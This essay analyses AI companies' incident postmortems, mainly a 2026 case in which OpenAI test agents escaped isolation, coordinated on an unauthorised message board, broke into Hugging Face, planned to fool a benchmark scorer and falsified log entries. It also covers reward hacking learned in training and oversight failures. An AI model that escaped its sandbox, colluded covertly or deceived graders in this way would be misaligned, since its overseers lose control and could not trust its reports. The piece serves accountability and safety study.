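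Other companies can reuse the tests behind these repairs more easily than the repairs themselves. Anthropic's check for unexpected characters could also have caught the Codex bug, which inserted Korean into an English answer, even though the two companies' bugs arose in different parts of their software. Engineers elsewhere can resume a coding session after an hour's break to see whether the model continues without losing track of its earlier work. They can also repeat OpenAI's comparison on their own rewards by listing the words that are more common in high-scoring answers than in low-scoring answers to the same task. This comparison requires no knowledge of the Nerdy reward, and it would find verbal habits other than mentioning goblins.

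The accounts are most similar on monitoring. Users noticed each problem before the company understood it. A complaint is far more useful if engineers can connect it to the exact conditions that caused the problem, so OpenAI improved Codex's feedback command to let the company trace a bad conversation to the hardware that ran it. OpenAI also moved all its staff to the same setup as its customers. Anthropic promised in April 2026 that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code.

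Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some faults appear only in real use. She proposes having reasoning models look for signs of failure in how users respond. This method might have found Claude's forgetfulness sooner, since users who have to repeat themselves tend to say so. It would probably work less well for flattery, which users may enjoy.

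General lessons are easier to state than to apply, however. In both September 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had struggled at first to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. After the first episode, it promised continuous tests of the servers running Claude, but these would not necessarily have caught faults in a separate coding tool. A competitor that copied only that promise could have missed such faults too.

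### Grading the four accounts

| Question | Anthropic, September 2025 | Codex, October 2025 | Anthropic, April 2026 | Goblins, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Specified for routing and token selection. The faulty setting is only named | Specified for repeated summaries. The token bug is only named | Reproducible for the prompt line, which is quoted. Otherwise specified | Specified: a reward for the Nerdy style |
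| How did that cause the failure? | Reproducible for the compiler bug. The effect of the wrong servers is only named | Specified: accuracy fell with each summary | Specified: lost reasoning, less thinking and shorter answers | Specified: creature words scored well and spread |
| Why did the checks miss it? | Specified: noisy tests, not run continuously on the live service | Named: staff use and main metrics showed nothing | Specified: narrow tests, and a display change that hid the bug | Named: the habit grew slowly, and no test result fell sharply |
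| Who decided to ship, and on what evidence? | Absent, apart from the belief that the workaround was unnecessary | Absent | Evidence specified for the effort setting and the prompt. The people are absent | Absent |
| What shows that the fix works? | Named: rollbacks and corrected code, with no test results | Named: a list of repairs, some unfinished | Specified for the prompt: a measured drop linked to the line. Otherwise named | Named: mentions fell in GPT-5.4, then rose in GPT-5.5 |

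The compiler bug is graded "reproducible", but reproducing it requires TPUs and a version of the compiler that still contains the bug. The goblin account could have received the same grade if OpenAI had published the instructions behind the Nerdy reward and a sample of the answers it scored. Another company could then have checked whether its own graders also favored answers that mentioned goblins.

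## The Hugging Face intrusion: OpenAI's report and the outside investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The models worked as agents in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Some of them got out and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They were trying to pass the test, and nobody had told them to break in. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

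OpenAI published its 37-page technical report on the intrusion on August 26. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came out the same day and runs to 91 pages. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Hugging Face had already described the attack from the victim's side, so readers can compare OpenAI's explanation with two others, each based on different evidence.

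### How the story came out

Hugging Face published two accounts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is dated July 16. A detailed technical timeline followed on July 27, according to the software company Elastic.

In the first account, Hugging Face reported that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack and that it did not know which model they ran on. It thought the model might be a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an open one without any, but neither guess was right. When its staff tried to analyse the attacker's logs with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked them because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff used an open model on their own servers instead, and Hugging Face advised other companies to have one ready before they need it.

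Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions for the July 27 timeline, according to a passage quoted in Schneier's (2026) *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. It released the details "because the technique matters more than the incident", according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach warned against taking Hugging Face's reassurances too broadly. For example, the company found no bulk copying of data in the logs it had reviewed, but this did not prove that nothing had left the company.

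OpenAI admitted its part on July 21. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, called that statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. By July 24, executives at other AI companies were demanding to know how the attack had happened. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, then asked OpenAI to release the details for the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

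OpenAI (2026) announced on July 29, in an update to its first statement, that METR and Redwood would assess the models' behaviour. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference in early August, it disclosed that its agents had broken into its own systems before they reached Hugging Face (Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026)). Willison found that the technical report mostly repeated the talk. He thought the biggest revelation came from the outside investigation, which found roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI had no legal duty to publish this much.

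### What OpenAI said caused the behaviour

OpenAI's main evidence was the agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. These accounts rely largely on that text when they describe what the agents wanted or believed.

OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high score. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which its tools could not do. It took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings more often as one of the research model's training runs went on.

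Agents had also learned during training to leave each other notes in shared services. OpenAI thinks this grew out of legitimate exercises in which agents cooperate through an official tool. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

The test gave the agents a reason to use these habits. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, but those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning effort were more likely to join the message board.

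The finding about effort is probably the better evidence of a cause, because OpenAI set the effort levels. But OpenAI did not say whether each level had the same mix of tasks. An agent that runs longer also has more time to find the board by chance. The 93 percent figure has a similar weakness, since an agent with an easy task finishes early.

The figure of 198 may also understate how many tasks were broken. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets, or about 270 to 360 tasks, cannot be exploited in the intended way. If that is right, OpenAI's models had produced correct answers to at least 70 tasks that had no legitimate solution, presumably by cheating. A competitor that looks for broken tasks by listing those its models never solve could miss these.

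OpenAI is more tentative about the role of training than about its test figures. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published with the technical report, the company wrote only that the rewarded behaviour "may have contributed" to what happened in July. It did not report training a version of the model without those rewards, and its graph of the probing covers only part of one training run. METR and Redwood did not study training, so nobody outside OpenAI has publicly checked this part of the explanation.

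OpenAI also called the incident an outlier. It attributed the incident to impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, a combination it described as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events." But OpenAI should have expected the messages by July, because agents had built a message board in May, were using one again in June, and made a new one on July 8, two days after OpenAI replaced the service that held the old one.

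The outside investigation supports OpenAI's view that the messages mattered. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took part in the board. But of the 533 agents active on it as the attack grew, more than 90 percent quickly joined the attack.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI disclosed three occasions on which its staff saw signs of trouble before the intrusion:

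| Date | What staff saw | Where OpenAI disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and internet access that OpenAI had forbidden | Technical report and companion post |
| June 27 | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | One paragraph of the technical report |
| July 4–5 | An outage of the service that held the message board, and evidence that agents had taken administrator control of it | Technical report and companion post |

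The June 27 alert is the most revealing. Responders found that agents were using an internal software store as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. On-call staff then advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. Agents kept using the store so heavily that it failed a week later.

After the outage, OpenAI repaired the store and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. It wrote that the leaders responsible for the response had not been aware of the message board or its significance. Responders had identified the board more than a week earlier, but the information evidently did not reach those leaders. The on-call staff may have thought scanning a network was normal in a hacking test, but OpenAI did not give their reasons.

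A competitor can learn a good deal from this without knowing anything about the software involved. OpenAI's alarm went off, and its staff correctly identified the cause. Another company could check whether its own on-call staff would recognise such behaviour as a reason to stop a test, and whether they would have to tell anyone else. Ezell and colleagues note that formal reporting systems in aviation and healthcare collect near misses as well as accidents. The events of May and June would have been well worth reporting to such a system.

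The repair also addressed only the software. The agents that rebuilt the board on July 8 ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board and internet access were available. The model retained what it had learned even after the store was replaced and the old messages were erased.

OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the June 27 decision, which outsiders would have had little chance of discovering. But it left the alert out of both the technical report's closing table of key events and the companion post, which far more people will read. The technical report also says early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the companion post says they "should have".

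### What the agents were looking for

In each ExploitGym task, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string, called a flag. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Hugging Face had inferred much the same from the attacker's actions, without access to the agents' reasoning. In the passage that Schneier quotes, it described the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal the test solutions.

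Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents hardly needed the answers, because within four hours they could work out the flag for any task. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, called this a universal way to cheat. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also examine how they had obtained the flag, and would fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw.

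The agents therefore spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would show how it worked. Wijk and colleagues wrote that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing answers. But the agents were mistaken about the scorer, which, as far as the investigators could tell, checked only the flag, so they could have submitted their flags at the start and received full marks.

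OpenAI came much closer to this view in its companion post. It wrote that most agents already had the correct flag and that many continued attacking Hugging Face because they thought the flag would not be enough. But in the same post it called looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, and it did not reconcile the two statements.

Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a solution. An agent that had a flag still lacked an approved way of getting it, which a record of someone else's successful run might have supplied. But Wijk and colleagues noted that many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and if they were right, no approved way existed. Wijk and colleagues also had better evidence than Hugging Face, because they could compare the agents' reasoning with their actions. On balance, their explanation of the attack itself is more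 convincing, although some agents may have begun by looking for answers.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the agents wanted answers, a developer should keep answers out of their reach, though that would have done little about agents that already had their flags. If the agents were worried about the scorer, the developer has to change what earns a high score, or what agents think earns one. Telling them truthfully that only the flag counted might have prevented the attack, but they would then have submitted the flags they had worked out, and OpenAI would have recorded excellent results for a model that had cheated.

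A better remedy is to reward an agent for reporting that a task is broken. The agent can then finish without deceiving anyone, whether its aim is to get the answer or to avoid a penalty from the scorer. In its companion post, OpenAI said it was expanding its use of graders that reward such reports. Removing impossible tasks would also help under either explanation, if a company can identify them.

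The investigators did not expect better security to be enough, though it is worth having regardless of the agents' goals. Cotra said the agents kept coordinating even after they found the answers, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

### The evidence that OpenAI's repairs work

OpenAI promised stricter isolation for its tests, more monitoring of agents' reasoning, changes to training and clearer rules for responding to alerts. It gave some evidence for two of these measures.

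The first concerns the safeguards around its commercial products, which were missing from the July tests. After the intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. Adding the instructions and surrounding software from one of its products could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. The result is useful because a competitor could run the same comparison. But OpenAI called the experiments preliminary and did not say which model it had tested. It had stopped running the research model by July 25, so the result may apply to a different model. OpenAI also named the product as ChatGPT in one part of the technical report and as Codex in another.

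OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It said its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on the same incident is weak evidence of how well it would catch a new one. OpenAI also did not report a false alarm rate.

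June 27 showed that an alert alone would not have been enough. Under OpenAI's new rules for the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This addresses the problem more directly than another monitor would, but the rules apply only if OpenAI classifies the behaviour as severe, which the on-call staff in June apparently did not do.

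### How the outsiders investigated

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days. After they complained that the data had gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days between July 29 and August 16. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR did not take payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000 (Wijk and colleagues).

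The outside investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The copy contained more than 70,000 messages and files from the period they studied. Each transcript recorded what one agent did and wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI chose the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. It added most of the others in August, using a simple search for agents that had used the board.

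A company that selects the evidence can leave out the worst of it, so the investigators checked for gaps. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Allowing for missing pieces within transcripts, they thought they had a little over 90 percent of it. Other investigators could copy this clever check, but it would not have caught OpenAI removing the same agents from both the board and the transcripts. There is no sign that OpenAI did so.

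Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators could not read them all. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They found no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out.

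The two reports also seem to conflict about whether the agents managed to falsify records. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, all of them small and obvious trials. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read different records from the ones it gave the investigators. Neither report establishes whether they did, and the answer matters to any company that relies on such transcripts to supervise its agents.

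### The limits OpenAI set

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, covering the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, the agents' collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last. It also set the period under review, June 26 to July 13, though virtually all the data came from July 7 onwards.

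The outside investigation excluded the training behind the behaviour, the earlier message boards in May and most of June, and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also did not assess the safeguards, OpenAI's response or its planned remedies. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they could not check its claims. They also could not run the research model to see what it would do under different conditions.

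OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published investigation. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased many of the others. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response. They state at the top of the published version that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

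One reader objected online that OpenAI had demanded extremely restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted outside investigators to control what they publish and to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes. The reader added that if companies would not agree to this, perhaps the law should compel them to after serious incidents.

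Wijk and colleagues defended the arrangement in a footnote, writing that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They acknowledged that these concerns had influenced their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by their conclusions. They also praised OpenAI for sharing more data when they asked.

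This is an unusually frank admission, and it suggests the tone may be gentler than it would otherwise have been. But the investigators published findings that fit poorly with OpenAI's report, including findings on motive and falsified records. The restricted scope is a more serious problem than the tone. The investigation is a good check on OpenAI's candor about what its agents did in July, but it is almost no check on its candor about what staff knew beforehand, why they let the June run continue, or whether the remedies will work. A company has more reason to protect itself on those questions.

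METR has proposed a more demanding arrangement. AI companies would track such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Outsiders would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

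With that access, investigators could have tested OpenAI's explanation as well as described the agents' behaviour. They could have given the research model the same impossible tasks in a sealed copy of the environment, sometimes telling it that only the flag counted and sometimes that the scorer would check its method. They could also have measured how often training had rewarded shortcuts. The proposal would do less to explain decisions such as the one on June 27, because investigators would also need internal messages and interviews with the staff involved.

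### What is still missing

Several gaps in the two reports would matter to a competitor:

- **The prompt.** Wijk and colleagues describe the agents' instructions but do not quote them. The agents were to use only the intended flaw, and the instructions claimed that any other method would fail. Since OpenAI's scorer apparently did not check the method, its own instructions may have encouraged the mistaken belief behind the attack. The exact wording would have let other companies test this, as xAI did by publishing Grok's old instructions.
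- **The training.** OpenAI gave examples of rewarded shortcuts but not the share of tasks in which they occurred. It also removed some details about how it had trained and used the research model from the outside investigation, citing intellectual property.
- **The agents' budgets.** OpenAI said that some agents could use far more reasoning than its products allow. The investigators had to remove figures for individual agents, so a competitor cannot tell how close its own tests come to that level.
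- **The restart.** OpenAI described the repairs it made before July 7, but not who approved the new tests or whether anyone argued against them.
- **The end of the attack.** Early on July 12, many agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. The investigators suspected that an outside process had killed them, but did not know what it was. The attack had therefore lost much of its strength before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

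### Grading OpenAI's report

In this case, the decision to ship becomes the decision to run the tests and keep them running.

| Question | OpenAI's technical report | Did the outside investigation cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Specified: a persistent new model, trained with rewards for out-of-scope shortcuts, on long runs without the usual safeguards | Partly: the models and the test, but not the training |
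| How did that cause the failure? | Specified: agents with unsolved tasks looked for ways to cheat and shared them. The stated motive is doubtful | Yes, with a different motive |
| Why did the checks miss it? | Specified: no monitoring of reasoning on these tests, and warnings that did not reach the right leaders | No |
| Who decided to run the tests, and on what evidence? | Specified for June 27: on-call staff, who knew of the message board. For the restart, only the repairs are specified | No |
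| What shows that the fix works? | Specified for the product safeguards: a hundredfold fall in preliminary tests. Otherwise mostly named | No |

The grade for the fourth question is generous, because OpenAI did not explain the on-call staff's advice. Even so, OpenAI's posts on GPT-4o did not identify anyone involved in the decision to release the update, even by role.

None of the answers is reproducible. ExploitGym's paper and code are public, so another company could run the same tasks with its own model in a properly isolated environment, but it would have to guess the prompt, the reasoning budgets and the training that made OpenAI's model so persistent.

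## Why detail is left out, and who else receives it

OpenAI's long report on the Hugging Face intrusion left out much that a competitor would want to know. A company may omit a detail because it does not know it, because competitors could copy it, because attackers could use it, or because someone could quote it in court. Companies rarely say which reason applies, but each should lead to different omissions. For example, a company that cannot explain why its model misbehaved can still say who approved the release, and one that wants to hide its training methods can still admit that testers objected.

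### When the company does not know the cause

Ezell and colleagues cite the flattering GPT-4o update as a case in which the cause was "not obvious even to OpenAI". They rely on OpenAI's own hedged wording, but the claim is easy to believe because OpenAI later needed months to trace the cause of its models' goblin habit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of six large developers, similarly warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that official reports may be premature and unreliable if their deadlines assume the company has already found the root cause.

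Ignorance explains only some of the gaps, though. A company normally has records of what it changed, which tests it ran and who approved the release. xAI must have known the wording of the edit it removed from Grok's prompt in May 2025. Google knew whether it had retrained its image model or reworded users' requests, and OpenAI knew how many people had tried the GPT-4o update in its A/B tests. None of the three companies published these facts.

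A company can also choose, in part, not to find out what caused a failure. To learn which change had made GPT-4o so flattering, OpenAI would have had to train the model several more times after withdrawing the update. The result would have given it some protection against repeating the mistake, but publishing it would have given competitors the same protection without the extra training. A company in that position has only a modest commercial reason to keep investigating.

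### Trade secrets, attackers and private data

OpenAI cited intellectual property when it removed details of the research model's training from the outside investigation. The worry is reasonable, because a developer may need many expensive experiments to find good graders and reward weights, and a rival could copy them quickly if they were published.

Competition is a weaker reason to withhold details about something that failed. If OpenAI had disclosed how much weight it gave to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the update it withdrew, rivals would mainly have learned what to avoid. Measurements of the model's flattery before and after the rollback would have revealed almost nothing about how to train a model. Researchers at Meta did publish how much weight they gave to each of three rewards for a chatbot with real users.

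California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which covers the most advanced AI models, contains a useful compromise. Developers must publish certain safety documents but may redact trade secrets. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. The rule doesn't cover postmortems, but a company could follow it voluntarily. If a postmortem said "We know the weight of this reward and are withholding it," readers could at least tell that the company knew the figure.

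Fear of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. Anyone who reads a jailbreak can use it until the developer fixes the weakness. The Frontier Model Forum plans to share some tools and resources privately because they are "too sensitive to release publicly" (*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*). But the danger often shrinks once the weakness is fixed. Hugging Face, for example, published its detailed timeline two weeks after it had shut out the last of OpenAI's agents.

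This reason hardly applies to most of the failures described so far. An attacker gains nothing from learning how Google tuned its image generator or why ChatGPT began flattering users. Even in the Hugging Face case, this reason could justify leaving out an unpatched flaw, but not the explanation on-call staff gave for letting the tests continue in June.

Private data can also be an obstacle to disclosure. The records that best explain an agent's mistake include its reasoning and browser history, which Ezell and colleagues describe as potentially sensitive. A company can't simply publish a customer's session to show where its agent went wrong, but it can build an artificial example that produces the same fault, as Anthropic did for its compiler bug.

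### What a postmortem can do in court

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* that Bonta wants a court to make the company change its practices and pay civil penalties under the state's Unfair Competition Law. CBS News reports in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that Bonta alleges OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, despite assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight.

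OpenAI had already disclosed several such signs in its August report, which made it very hard for the company to deny them. Bonta could have learned of them from that report or from his own inquiry, since he had subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

The wording of a public statement can also matter in a lawsuit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI had called the attack evidence of what capable agents can do "without proper safeguards", and Bonta accuses the company of testing models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary" to protect the public. OpenAI was drawing a general lesson, not admitting that it had broken the law, but a lawyer could ask why it did not apply that lesson before July.

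A year earlier, four former technology officials from federal agencies had shown how to read a postmortem for this purpose. In Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025), they contrasted the company's admission that it had no release test for sycophancy with its published rules for its models, which include "don't be sycophantic". They also contrasted its decision to launch despite testers' doubts with its public promises of rigorous measurement. An enforcer could use such contrasts to argue that a company misled its customers. The former officials then listed what they still wanted to know, including what internal messages showed about the risk and who had authorised the release. Because OpenAI had disclosed the missing test, investigators had a good idea of which documents to request.

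American evidence law gives a published postmortem little protection. Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. But under Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a company's own statement is not hearsay when its opponent offers it.

Rule 407 bars plaintiffs from using a later safety measure to prove negligence or a defect, because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix their products. Plaintiffs may still use the measure for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes this. The rule does not necessarily cover the investigation behind a repair. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), a federal appeals court declined to extend the rule to tests that followed a helicopter crash. California has broadly similar rules for cases in its own courts, including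 Bonta's.

Lawyers can keep some internal work private. Attorney-client privilege covers communications made to obtain legal advice, but not the facts in them, so an engineer may still have to testify about what she saw. Some courts have recognised a separate privilege for candid self-criticism, and others have rejected it. That privilege would be very unlikely to protect an analysis the company had published on its website.

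In the invented booking assistant example, a customer who lost money on a false booking could quote the company's statements that the grader was given only the last message and that no test checked the booking records. The company could probably exclude evidence that it later gave the grader those records if he offered it to prove negligence. A company is therefore legally safer if it writes a lot about its repairs and little about what it knew beforehand.

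Many of the public accounts leave out detail, including Google's on Gemini and OpenAI's first post on GPT-4o, and almost none of the companies said who had approved a release. Fear of lawsuits could explain this, but so could a wish to reassure people. The tradition of blameless postmortems also discourages engineers from naming colleagues, though it doesn't justify leaving out the evidence those colleagues acted on. None of the companies has publicly cited legal risk as its reason for an omission.

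Silence also protects a company less once a lawsuit is under way, because the plaintiff can then demand documents and question staff under oath. It helps most before that, when a possible plaintiff does not yet know enough to sue. A company therefore has most reason to hide facts that outsiders could not discover on their own, such as OpenAI's decision to let the June run continue.

The intrusion had been front-page news for weeks before Bonta began investigating, and Hugging Face could have described the attack whatever OpenAI did, so it would be wrong to conclude that OpenAI was sued because it was open. Lecher reports that Bonta also complained that OpenAI had given too little detail about dozens of other incidents. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the alleged violations include misleading statements to consumers and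 the public. A company can reduce the risk of that accusation by being more careful about what it claims for its safety measures before anything goes wrong.

### Why companies publish anyway

Customers can demand an explanation and leave if they do not get one. Anthropic promised its September 2025 postmortem to people who were paying for Claude and had complained for weeks. Many were programmers, who could easily switch to another tool and were likely to notice a bad explanation. Google gave users of Gemini's image feature a far less detailed explanation. This was partly because the faults were different, but it probably also helped that Anthropic's customers knew what to ask for.

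Pressure from the press and other companies works more quickly, but it does not guarantee much detail. xAI explained its May 2025 fault under such pressure but withheld the wording of the edit. OpenAI faced similar pressure in July 2026 from Hugging Face and executives at other AI companies.

Publishing can even help in a legal dispute, because the company can cite it in its defence. After Bonta's subpoena, OpenAI's spokesman pointed out that the company had notified affected organisations and published its findings. After the lawsuit, he told CBS News that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem.

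There is little evidence on recruitment. According to Georgetown Law's brief, nearly half of OpenAI's researchers on the safety of highly capable AI reportedly left in the months after the company dissolved one of its safety teams in May 2024. One of that team's leaders had complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A reputation for carelessness may therefore drive staff away, but nobody has shown that a good postmortem attracts them.

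A company also has good reason to publish a fact first, in its own words, if it expects employees to reveal it. California forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general or federal authorities. New York's attorney general is encouraging complaints from people in the industry, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Current and former OpenAI employees gave The New York Times much of its fuller account of the GPT-4o update.

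### What companies must tell governments

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers four situations:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and this leads to death or injury.
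- A catastrophic risk becomes real harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.
- A developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or suffers injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

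The state's form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A company could fill in the form without explaining the cause or naming anyone who made a decision. A company that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires the same four items but allows much less time (New York State Senate's *Section 1422*, 2026). Companies report to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which has already opened its portal (National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois will have similar requirements from the start of 2027, plus independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

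The European Union asks for more about causes. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice of July 2025, which companies may sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines. Signatories have two days to make a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

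The code also requires a root cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues noted that the third draft already included this requirement, but that the EU had not explained how to conduct the analysis or what information to use. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 but is still subject to the Act's own reporting duty.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025 |
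| First report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate rule |
| Usual recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
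| Root cause required? | No | No | Yes, under the code |
| Does the public see the report? | No, only anonymised, combined information each year from 2027 | No, only anonymised, combined information each year from 2028 | No duty to publish it |

The California and New York laws probably wouldn't cover most of the failures compared so far. Grok's antisemitic posts did harm, but not the kind the California law describes.

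The Hugging Face intrusion is the incident most likely to qualify for reporting. It apparently injured nobody, so if OpenAI had to report it, that would probably be under the rule on deception. Its agents did write false entries in records and plan to fool a scorer. But lawyers could dispute whether the test was designed to provoke the deception and whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Companies submit these reports confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and the reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed one.

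Large developers must also send California and New York regular summaries of how they have assessed catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries could contain more about unreleased research models like the one in the intrusion, but they are also confidential.

The penalties are unlikely to make developers disclose much detail, partly because a short report that omits the cause is not a violation. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for false or misleading statements, according to McGuireWoods (2025). That is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue that makes a developer "large" under the law.

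Other governments may see the reports. New York's office can pass them to other agencies, and the copies remain exempt from the state's public-records law. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, September 2026) proposes that states exchange them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Officials could then notice that two companies had reported similar faults, which the companies themselves might not know.

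Competitors will get only the annual summaries. If officials receive just two or three reports in a year, they will struggle to describe a cause without revealing whose model was involved. New York's office must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The summaries may be useful for counting incidents, but engineers probably won't find a technical lesson in them.

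### What companies tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum offers a more direct route. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists:

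- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data
- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model
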